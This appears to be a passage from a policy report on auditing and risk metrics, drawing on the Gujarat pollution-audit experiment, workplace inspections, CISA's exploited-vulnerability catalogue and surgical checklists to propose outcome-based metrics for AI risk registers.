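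The scheme had strict rules on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

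Plants could shop around for auditors, so auditors could win business by being lenient and cheap. The board did not trust the reports and barely reviewed them. Factory owners asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up, but they lost.

### Four changes

The researchers and the board ran an experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. In 2009 and 2010, a randomly chosen 233 plants had audits under a new system, while the other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system made four changes:

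- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

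Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The table uses the researchers' estimates to compare the auditors' readings with the colleges' for eight air and water pollutants.

| System | Readings above the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings above the legal limit, according to back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 15.5% | 44.3% |
| New | 33.1% | 38.5% |

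Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they were less likely to report that a plant was within the limit when they worked under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from more honest auditors joining the new system.

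### Readings just below the limit

The limit for particles in chimney gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% exceeded it.

The auditors had made up many of their readings. The bunching alone would not prove this, because true readings could also bunch below the limit. Cleaning chimney gases costs money, so plants might clean them just enough to pass, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet. In the back-checks, however, only 19% of readings fell in the range where the auditors' readings bunched, and 59% exceeded the limit.

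The back-checks also found more chimneys with very low emissions than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a reading just below the limit than to measure a chimney properly and document a very low one. An auditor may therefore report a false reading even for a plant that meets the limit.

Researchers could look for the same pattern in AI audits. If many hiring tools in New York had impact ratios of 0.80 or 0.81 and hardly any had 0.78 or 0.79, auditors might have adjusted the results to satisfy the four-fifths rule. But suppliers might instead have adjusted their tools until they just passed. Somebody would have to repeat the audits with the same data to find out which had happened.

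### The worst polluters made the cuts

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research centre the four researchers belong to, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction came from water pollutants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

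The size of the effect is less certain than the fall in false reports, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a history of violations.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This pattern fits the way the board punished plants, because an honest report was a serious threat only to the worst polluters. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

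The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, since the pollution they reported jumped when the bonus began, but the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. They doubt that higher pay alone would have worked, because an unmonitored auditor could simply have kept the extra money. Back-checks alone might also have done little if auditors still needed a lenient reputation to be rehired.

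### What the regulator did next

The board adopted much of the new system across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, its software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study, adds that academic experts recheck the auditors' work, but does not mention a bonus for accuracy. In 2020, the board was still planning to assign auditors at random, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

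Neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports how much pollution decreased under the statewide scheme. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who do the back-checks could eventually collude with auditors.

India has since extended the idea to the whole country. National rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of environmental auditors but leave their fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits that a project's own developer assigns, so it is unclear how widely random assignment will apply. In March 2026 the government chose the National Productivity Council to run the scheme, but the council's web page, *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, still lists the application forms for auditors as coming soon.

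### Who should pay AI auditors?

AI companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, including the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Employers do the same under New York's hiring law. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to try a different arrangement, though it doesn't show that changing who pays would be enough.

An accreditation body could charge every company a fixed fee, assign certifiers at random and have a second team repeat some of the tests. For example, both teams could send the same 300 requests to the retailer's chatbot and count the leaked addresses. Repeat tests are easier to compare for a chatbot than for a factory, because the retailer could preserve the exact version that the first team tested, whereas a factory's emissions can change from one day to the next.

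The comparison is much weaker for risks that have no agreed measure. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same standard methods and compared their results with legal limits. The state has since installed devices that send live particle readings to the regulator. No instrument measures how much an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon. Two honest teams could reach different conclusions because one included better biologists or wrote better prompts. Paying auditors to match the results of a second team could then penalize auditors who were more skilled than that team.

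Random assignment also requires enough auditors who can do the same job. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat experiment each year. Probably far fewer organisations can test the most capable AI models, and each would need time to learn how a company's systems work. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year.

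Even accurate audits need to carry consequences for bad results. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off utilities at about one in ten of the plants, so owners had reason to take a bad report seriously. A later trial in Surat shows that incentives can matter even when measurements are good. All 344 factories already had the live monitoring devices, but J-PAL reports that those the researchers randomly placed in an emissions trading market polluted 20% to 30% less than the others. New York's hiring law, by contrast, sets no penalty for a bad audit result.

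### More inspections, similar pollution

The same researchers also tested whether the board could reduce pollution by inspecting plants more often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that randomly chosen plants became more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but their average pollution did not fall significantly.

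The extra inspections went to plants at random, so they often missed the extreme polluters, for whom the board reserves its costly penalties. The 2018 version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* estimates that inspections of plants the board chose led to three times as much pollution control as the same number of random inspections.

The extra inspections took place but did little to reduce pollution, which is a clear example of means–ends decoupling. The board could have reported the doubling of inspections and citations as a success. An AI regulator that counted audits completed or notices issued could make the same mistake. It would probably do more good by sending most of its inspectors to the riskiest products and a few to products chosen at random, to learn what inspections achieve.

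### Random inspections in California

Random inspections had better results in California. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 others that the agency could have chosen but didn't. The workplaces in each pair were in the same industry and region and, where possible, had a similar number of employees.

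The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims, because inspectors often find that employers' own injury logs are incomplete and tell employers to improve them. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Researchers relying on the logs might have mistaken better record-keeping after inspections for an increase in injuries caused by inspections.

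Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their injury claims cost 26% less. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no evidence that inspections cost jobs or drove firms out of business. The estimate for sales was much less precise, consistent with anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the certification studies provide, but the inspectors can impose fines, and employers neither choose nor pay them. The study also covers only one agency, one type of inspection and single-site firms with at least 10 employees. Employers may have fixed the violations that inspectors cited, learned from the inspectors' advice or given safety more attention. The study does not distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot measure whether the threat of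 an inspection made other workplaces safer.

For AI, the result supports giving regulators the power to inspect products before anyone complains. New York's consumer and worker agency could choose employers at random, inspect how they use hiring software and later compare their impact ratios with those of employers it did not choose. A similar study of the few companies that build the most capable models would not work, because the catastrophes their frameworks address are too rare for a study to compare their rates.

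### Proof that employers fixed the hazards

The California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025) reviewed 60 Cal/OSHA case files from July 2019 to June 2024. In five of the 11 reviewed inspections that followed complaints and led to citations, the agency lacked evidence that the employer had corrected all the hazards.

In one case, inspectors cited an employer for badly adjusted guards on cutting machines. The file contained the employer's signed statement that it had fixed the problem, but no photographs of the guards. State law generally requires the signed statement, but for many violations the agency decides whether to require supporting evidence.

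The agency also rarely went back to check whether employers had corrected violations. The law requires follow-up inspections for a random sample of at least 20% of the inspections that found serious violations the employer did not correct on the spot. The State Auditor estimated that probably hundreds of inspections found such violations over the five years, but the agency carried out only 16 follow-up inspections of any kind. Managers blamed a lack of staff, and 32% of the agency's posts were vacant in the final year.

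The findings show that a regulator can close a case based on a document that records a repair but contains no evidence that it happened. The missing evidence does not prove that hazards such as unsafe guards remained when the employer signed the form. The findings also do not contradict the earlier study, which measured injuries directly and covered a different period and type of inspection.

An AI regulator could easily ask for better proof. If the retailer said it had fixed its chatbot, the regulator could request the exact messages that had made it reveal addresses and send them again from its own office, whereas a safety inspector would have to travel to the factory to look at the machine guards.

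## Metrics that would track actual mitigation

A regulator can measure whether a chatbot still leaks addresses by resending the messages that once made it do so. Companies could take similar measurements for every risk in their registers and report the results alongside the usual counts of entries recorded and closed.

| Metric | Formula | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of expected harm removed | Sum of (expected harm × tested reduction) ÷ sum of expected harm | An estimate of each risk's likelihood and severity, and a test of each fix | The estimates may be little better than guesses |
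| Tested reduction in failure rate | 1 − (failure rate after the fix ÷ failure rate before it) | The same kind of test, run before and after | The test may be easier than real use |
| Time to fix, with open items counted | Days until half of all findings are fixed | Opening and closing dates for every finding | A useless fix counts as much as a good one |
| Re-test failure | Closed items that fail ÷ closed items re-tested | A random sample of closed items, and testers independent of the people who closed them | Small samples give rough answers |
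| Recurrence | Fixed items that fail again within a set period ÷ fixed items watched for that period | Repeated tests and incident reports | The figure looks good if nobody checks |
| Total harm after growth in use | Uses × failure rate × average harm per failure | Usage counts, plus tests or incident reports | A useful product looks worse as it becomes popular |

Some of these metrics are well established. Medical researchers routinely report reductions in failure rates and count patients who have not yet recovered, and software teams track bugs that come back. The colleges that repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat measured something close to re-test failure. This report proposes the share of expected harm removed and total harm after growth in use, both built from standard measures. It also proposes reporting all six metrics for an AI risk register.

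### A register that is 80% closed

Suppose a pharmacy chain has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and arranges repeat prescriptions. The assistant's risk register lists five risks, and staff have closed four, meaning they have finished the planned response to each.

| Risk | Expected harm per year | Status | Tested reduction | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to warn about a dangerous combination of medicines | $500,000 | Open | None yet | $0 |
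| Shows a customer someone else's prescriptions | $80,000 | Closed | 50% | $40,000 |
| Reorders the wrong medicine | $40,000 | Closed | 75% | $30,000 |
| Promises refunds that the company doesn't owe | $20,000 | Closed | 50% | $10,000 |
| Makes errors when it answers in Spanish | $60,000 | Closed | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $700,000 | 80% closed | | $80,000 |

Expected harm has fallen only from $700,000 to $620,000, or about 11%, yet a manager could truthfully report that the company has recorded every known risk and closed 80% of them. Staff closed the entry for errors in Spanish after writing a quality policy, but the assistant still makes as many of those errors as before.

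If the staff had instead worked only on the missed warnings and reduced them by 60%, the closure rate would have been 20% and expected harm would have fallen by $300,000, or about 43%.

The $500,000 estimate could easily be wrong, but cutting missed warnings by 60% would still remove more harm than the other four closures combined as long as the true figure was above about $133,000. The four smaller fixes might still be the right place to start if they took an afternoon each and the large one took a year. The people who should be making that choice can't see it from a closure rate.

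Adding up the harms also requires putting them on a common scale, and people will disagree about how much worse a poisoning is than an embarrassing disclosure. A company can instead report each harm in its own units, such as missed warnings per 10,000 questions. It would then have no single total, but it could still show whether each risk has fallen.

### Testing one fix

The 60% reduction in failures has to be measured with a test. Suppose the pharmacy's testers draw 200 questions at random from a large pool in which customers mention two medicines that are dangerous together. The assistant fails to warn the customer in 30 cases, or 15%. After the fix, the testers draw another 200 questions from the same pool, and the assistant fails in 12, or 6%.

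reduction = 1 − (0.06 ÷ 0.15) = 60%

Another 200 questions would probably give a slightly different answer. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio between the two failure rates, which here is 0.4. Its standard error is:

√(1/12 − 1/200 + 1/30 − 1/200) ≈ 0.327

The natural logarithm of 0.4 is −0.916. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −1.556 to −0.276, which corresponds to ratios from 0.21 to 0.76. The 95% interval for the reduction is therefore about 24% to 79%.

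This range is wide, but narrow enough for the decision. If the $500,000 estimate is right, even a 24% reduction would remove about $120,000 of expected harm a year, more than the other four closures did. With 2,000 questions in each round and the same failure rates, the interval would shrink to between 51% and 67%.

The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn, not for the possibility that real customers ask harder ones or that the 12 remaining failures involve the deadliest combinations. Testers should also count how many ordinary questions the assistant now refuses to answer, because an assistant that refused everything would pass. Anthropic's researchers did this when they tested their jailbreak filters.

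### Findings that are still open

Many organisations report the average time they take to fix a problem. Suppose the pharmacy's security team finds ten faults on the same day. It fixes four of them in 10 days, and the other six are still open after 200 days. The average for closed faults is only 10 days because it leaves out the six that are still open. The median for all ten is more than 200 days, because the team has fixed fewer than half of them. If it fixed the remaining six today, the average would rise to 124 days.

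An average over closed items can also get worse when a team does good work. If the team fixes one of the six old faults on day 200, its average rises from 10 days to 48. A manager judged on that number would score better by leaving old faults open.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends before every patient has recovered. They use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which multiplies together a series of fractions, one for each day on which somebody recovers:

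share still open = product of (1 − items fixed that day ÷ items open and under observation just before)

For the pharmacy's ten faults, the only such day is day 10, so the share still open is 1 − 4/10, or 60%. If two of the six open faults are only five days old, nobody knows yet whether they will still be open on day 10, so the calculation leaves them out from day 5. The share still open at day 10 is then 1 − 4/8, or 50%.

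The method assumes the team will fix new faults about as quickly as it fixed older ones. It also counts a fault as fixed whenever someone marks it fixed, so re-tests are needed to check the fixes.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) applied this method to software flaws for the cybersecurity company Bitsight. Edwards separates speed from completeness, since an organisation could fix a handful of flaws within days and leave hundreds untouched. Reporting the median time to fix alongside the share still open after a fixed period, such as 28 days, would reveal such a backlog.

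### The US catalogue of exploited flaws

Software security has much better data on fixes than AI does. Since November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, software flaws that attackers have used. Under the original rules in *BOD 22-01*, CISA could add a flaw only if it had an identification number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. CISA estimated that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws, so agencies could use the catalogue to decide which flaws to fix first.

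Federal civilian agencies normally had two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if its identification number dated from before 2021. If an agency couldn't apply the remedy in time, it had to take the affected system off its network. CISA gave no waivers, so an agency could not comply by signing a form to accept the risk. This rule is much stricter than NIST's AI framework, which lets a company respond to a high-priority risk by documenting that it accepts the risk. But CISA did not penalise agencies that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

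CISA (2026) announced a replacement directive on 10 June. The deadline now depends on whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether outsiders can reach the system over a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives them partial or total control. The table condenses the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

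| Deadline | Flaws in the catalogue | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Total control, and the system is public or the attack is automatable | None |
| 3 days | Partial control, public and automatable | Total control, public and automatable |
| 14 days | All others | Public, and either automatable or giving total control, but not both |
| 60 days | None | Public only, or automatable on a system that is not public |
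| Next major upgrade | None | Neither public nor automatable |

Agencies do not have to meet these deadlines in every case until about 7 December 2026. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the order includes a check for intruders because a fix rarely removes an attacker who has already got in. AI companies could borrow this step. When the pharmacy stops its assistant from showing people the wrong prescriptions, it should also find out whose prescriptions the assistant has already shown.

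### How quickly organisations fix listed flaws

Edwards used Bitsight's scans of more than a million organisations to measure how quickly they fixed the flaws in CISA's catalogue. Organisations fixed half of all detections of these flaws within about 175 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws, but they met CISA's deadlines for only 40% of the catalogue flaws. Federal agencies, for which the deadlines were binding, were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet them, a difference of roughly 15 percentage points.

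This suggests that binding deadlines help, though agencies differ from private companies in other ways and the deadlines weren't randomly assigned. The scans also covered only about a fifth of the catalogue and mostly missed systems that can't be reached from the internet.

The Record's *CISA: Agencies seeing steep decrease in known exploited vulnerabilities on federal networks* reports that a CISA official told Congress that the agencies it oversees had fixed more than 12 million instances of catalogue flaws in two years, and that the share of flaws exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. The second figure is much more informative because the share left exposed falls only if agencies keep up, whereas the number of fixes can rise simply because they have more flaws to fix.

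Recent figures for organisations in general are worse. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the 13,000 or so organisations in Verizon's annual study of data breaches fully fixed 26% of catalogue flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

The security company Qualys supplied data for that study. Its blog post *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) puts the median time from detection to closure at 9 days, unchanged from before. The three published medians are 9, 43 and about 175 days. They differ partly because they cover different organisations and periods, and partly because they use different definitions. Time from detection to closure can be measured only for closed flaws, whereas Edwards's estimate also uses open ones. A company free to choose its own definition might well choose the one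 that gives 9 days.

None of these figures measures how many break-ins the catalogue has prevented. Verizon found that exploited flaws were the way in for 31% of breaches with a known entry point, up from 20%, but the share might have been higher without the catalogue.

AI companies would also need a different definition of "fixed". A scanner can usually detect whether a computer has a security update, but the pharmacy's assistant still missed 6% of dangerous combinations after its fix. The company would therefore have to decide in advance what failure rate is low enough to close the entry.

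### When use grows faster than fixes work

Total harm can rise even as the failure rate falls. If the pharmacy's fix cuts the rate of missed warnings by 60% and the number of relevant questions then triples, total harm becomes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 times what it was. It would be unchanged if the number of questions grew to 2.5 times its original level.

Something similar has happened with software flaws. Abbasi reports that instances of catalogue flaws in Qualys's data rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, while the number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million. These counts imply that the share still open fell from about 45% to 35%, so organisations were fixing a larger proportion of flaws while the backlog grew almost sixfold. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap, but Qualys sells products for managing vulnerabilities, so that conclusion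 warrants more caution than the counts.

The total harm through the assistant could rise while harm to the public falls. Some customers who now ask it about their medicines might previously have asked nobody, and a few of them would have been poisoned. A company should therefore publish both the rate and the total, and where possible compare the product with whatever people used before.

### Repairs that never worked and repairs that wore off

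The re-test failure rate is the share of closed entries whose harm a tester can still cause, and it can reveal entries that should never have been closed. Suppose a pharmacy has closed 200 entries in its risk register over several years, and an independent tester picks 20 at random and tries to cause each harm again. If five attempts succeed, the failure rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 49%. That is enough to show that the company closes entries too easily, but far too imprecise to rank it against a competitor. The sample must be random because the people who closed the entries would otherwise choose the ones they had fixed best.

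Recurrence measures whether fixes that once worked have stopped working, for example after an update to the underlying model. The tester should repeat the original test after every such change, and on a fixed schedule in case the company misses a change.

The main difficulty in counting recurrences is deciding which failures are the same. When the retailer's chatbot began leaking addresses through the returns system, an engineer could have called it a new fault because the cause was new, but to a customer it was the old problem again. Counting recurrences by harm rather than technical cause gives a more accurate figure and discourages teams from closing an old entry and opening a new one for the same harm.

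### Near-complete use of a surgical checklist

Companies might prefer to measure whether staff use a safety procedure, because this is cheaper than measuring harm. A well-known warning comes from surgery, where Haynes and colleagues reported the results of a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in 2009. Deaths within 30 days of an operation fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications fell from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist.

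*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after they adopted a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Hospitals reported near-complete use of the checklist, but the risk of death did not fall significantly from 0.71%, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

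Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health replied in an accompanying editorial that the self-reported compliance of "100%" was unlikely (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*). Members of a surgical team can tick every box without talking to one another. Robblee, Weiser and colleagues (2014) took up Leape's point about diligence in *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, a set of letters to the journal, and described the checklist as a tool for reducing communication errors. Other critics objected that three months was too short for hospitals to learn to use the checklist well.

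Sceptics of the checklist replied that the studies that found very large benefits compared hospitals before and after adoption without a randomly chosen control group, and so may have overestimated the effect. The Ontario study had the same weakness, although it covered a whole province instead of a few keen hospitals.

It also could have missed a modest benefit, though it was unlikely to miss one as large as the effect reported in 2009. A death rate of 0.71% means about 710 deaths per 100,000 operations, and two totals of that size can easily differ by 10% through chance. The checklist might have prevented 60 deaths in three months without producing a statistically significant result.

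The study shows that reported use of a checklist is a poor substitute for measuring outcomes, not that checklists are useless. The hospitals' reports would look the same whether surgical teams were only ticking boxes or were using the checklist properly to little effect. An AI company that reports that 98% of its teams completed a safety review has the same problem, and could start to solve it by sending someone to observe a random sample of the reviews.

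### Ranking technical and administrative controls

Safety engineers often judge a fix by its type before anyone has tested it. The hierarchy of controls, a widely used ranking published by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, puts measures that remove a hazard at the top and measures that rely on people's behaviour near the bottom.

| Level, from strongest to weakest | Example |
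|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop the assistant from discussing medicines |
| Substitution | Replace its answers with results from a drug-interaction database |
| Engineering | Add software that checks each answer and blocks dangerous ones |
| Administrative | Have a pharmacist review the conversations |
| Personal protection | Tell customers to check the answer themselves |

The ranking is appealing here because administrative controls are mostly rules and training, which are easy to confuse with documentation, and a company can adopt them without anyone changing what they do. A software block also works overnight, when the pharmacist is asleep.

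But health care researchers have criticised the ranking. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) classified 42 controls that clinical teams at four British hospitals had planned after searching for hazards: 35 were administrative, six were engineering and one was substitution. By the usual ranking, most of these controls were weak.

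Liberati and colleagues argue that the ranking may be at fault. It puts all training in one category, although a lecture and a realistic simulation may have very different effects. It doesn't account for how well a control fits the hazard, so a machine may rank above a lesson even if the problem is that staff don't know the procedure. It also leaves out whether managers and influential doctors support the change, which often determines whether a measure lasts.

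The categories are also less clear than they look. Two of the researchers classified the controls independently and agreed on about 86% of them. They counted prescribing software as an engineering control even though it worked by making a pharmacist check each prescription. Their study did not compare how well the 42 controls protected patients, so it doesn't show that the administrative ones were effective, though it does give a reason to test them before dismissing them.

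For AI, the ranking is most useful for generating options and deciding how often to re-test. Suppose the pharmacy tries its two middle options on separate sets of 200 questions. The software block reduces missed warnings from 30 to 12, and a pharmacist's review reduces them to 6. On this evidence, the company should prefer the pharmacist if it can afford one. It should also re-test the pharmacist's review more often than it would the block, including on a busy Saturday, because a tired person's performance is more likely to slip than that of an unchanged block.

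### Harms too rare to count

One objection to these metrics is that they fail for the risks that matter most. No AI model has helped to cause a pandemic, so a count of such disasters would be zero before and after any safeguard was added. Expected harm doesn't help much either, because it depends on likelihoods that nobody can reliably tell apart. If a disaster would cost $10 billion, a yearly likelihood of 1 in 1,000 gives an expected harm of $10 million a year, while 1 in 100,000 gives $100,000. The choice between them would decide whether the risk dominated the register or barely counted.

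A company should therefore keep catastrophic risks out of the total and measure the safeguards against them directly. Testers can attack a filter thousands of times even if no real attacker has succeeded. Anthropic tested its jailbreak filters this way. Such tests measure how often the filter fails and can show that one version is better than another, but they don't measure how likely a disaster is.

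The number of trials also limits what a perfect score can show. If a safeguard passes all n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. After 200 clean trials, it could still be as high as 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean trials, and the result would apply only to attacks like those tested.

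Companies often rely on several safeguards at once. A filter that misses 4% of attacks and a monitor that misses 10% would together miss only 0.4% if their failures were unrelated. But if the attacks that get past the filter also get past the monitor, the figure could be as high as 4%. Testers therefore need to attack the whole system instead of multiplying the results for its parts.

The catalogue of exploited flaws shows both the value of outcome data and the danger of waiting for it. A flaw enters the catalogue only after somebody has exploited it. CISA's figures, published with the original directive, show that attackers had used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure. This delay may be tolerable when the harm is a stolen password, but not when it is a biological weapon. The 2026 directive partly addresses the problem by setting deadlines for flaws outside the catalogue, including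 three days for the most dangerous. Some organisations also act early without being told to. Abbasi counts 63.7 million instances that they fixed in 2025 before CISA listed the flaw, about 12% of the total.

### Gaming the numbers

The other serious objection is that people will manipulate any metric that affects their pay or their company's reputation. The share of expected harm removed can be manipulated. If the pharmacy's managers re-rated the missed warnings from $500,000 to $100,000, the total on paper would drop to $300,000. The same four closures would then appear to have removed 27% of the harm instead of 11%, although no customer would be any safer.

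Companies should be allowed to re-rate risks, because estimates sometimes need correcting. A company could calculate the metric from its original estimates, publish the revised figure next to it and explain each change.

US agencies have a similar temptation, because mislabelling a public system as non-public could gain them eight weeks. If attackers can automate the use of a flaw outside the catalogue and take total control with it, the deadline is three days on a public system and 60 days on one that isn't public. CISA makes mislabelling harder by requiring agencies to keep giving it access for its own scans and to confirm their exposed internet addresses every quarter. Agencies can also gain the time legitimately. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that taking a system off the internet can change its deadline,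 which is reasonable because fewer attackers can then reach it.

Easy tests, like the version of the email benchmark in which the model leaked nothing, are harder to detect. The pharmacy could reduce this problem by having someone outside the product team draw the test questions after the fix is final. New questions also make it harder to tailor the fix to the test. The repeat audit of facial analysis software reused the original photographs, so it couldn't rule out such tailoring.

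The easiest way to raise a closure rate without reducing risk is to accept risks on paper. If the pharmacy's managers formally accepted the risk of missed drug warnings and closed the entry, their closure rate would reach 100%. Recording every acceptance as a 0% reduction, and counting the item as open when calculating the time to fix, would correct for this. The share of harm removed would then stay at 11%.

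A company can also improve its figures by looking for problems less. It should therefore report how many tests it ran and how many conversations it searched, so that readers can tell whether a drop in reported problems reflects fewer problems or less checking.

The metrics should be used together because a trick that improves one often worsens another. For example, closing entries too early shortens the time to fix but increases the number that fail a re-test. This works only if somebody has the time and independence to re-test entries. Mascellino reports that Denis Calderone, the chief technology officer of a security company, raised this doubt about the new federal directive. Given deep cuts to CISA's budget and workforce, he asked who would make sure that agencies carried out real risk assessments instead of ticking a box.

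Even limited re-testing can deter false closures. If a manager has falsely closed 10 of the pharmacy's 200 entries, a tester who checks 20 at random has about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one of those 10.
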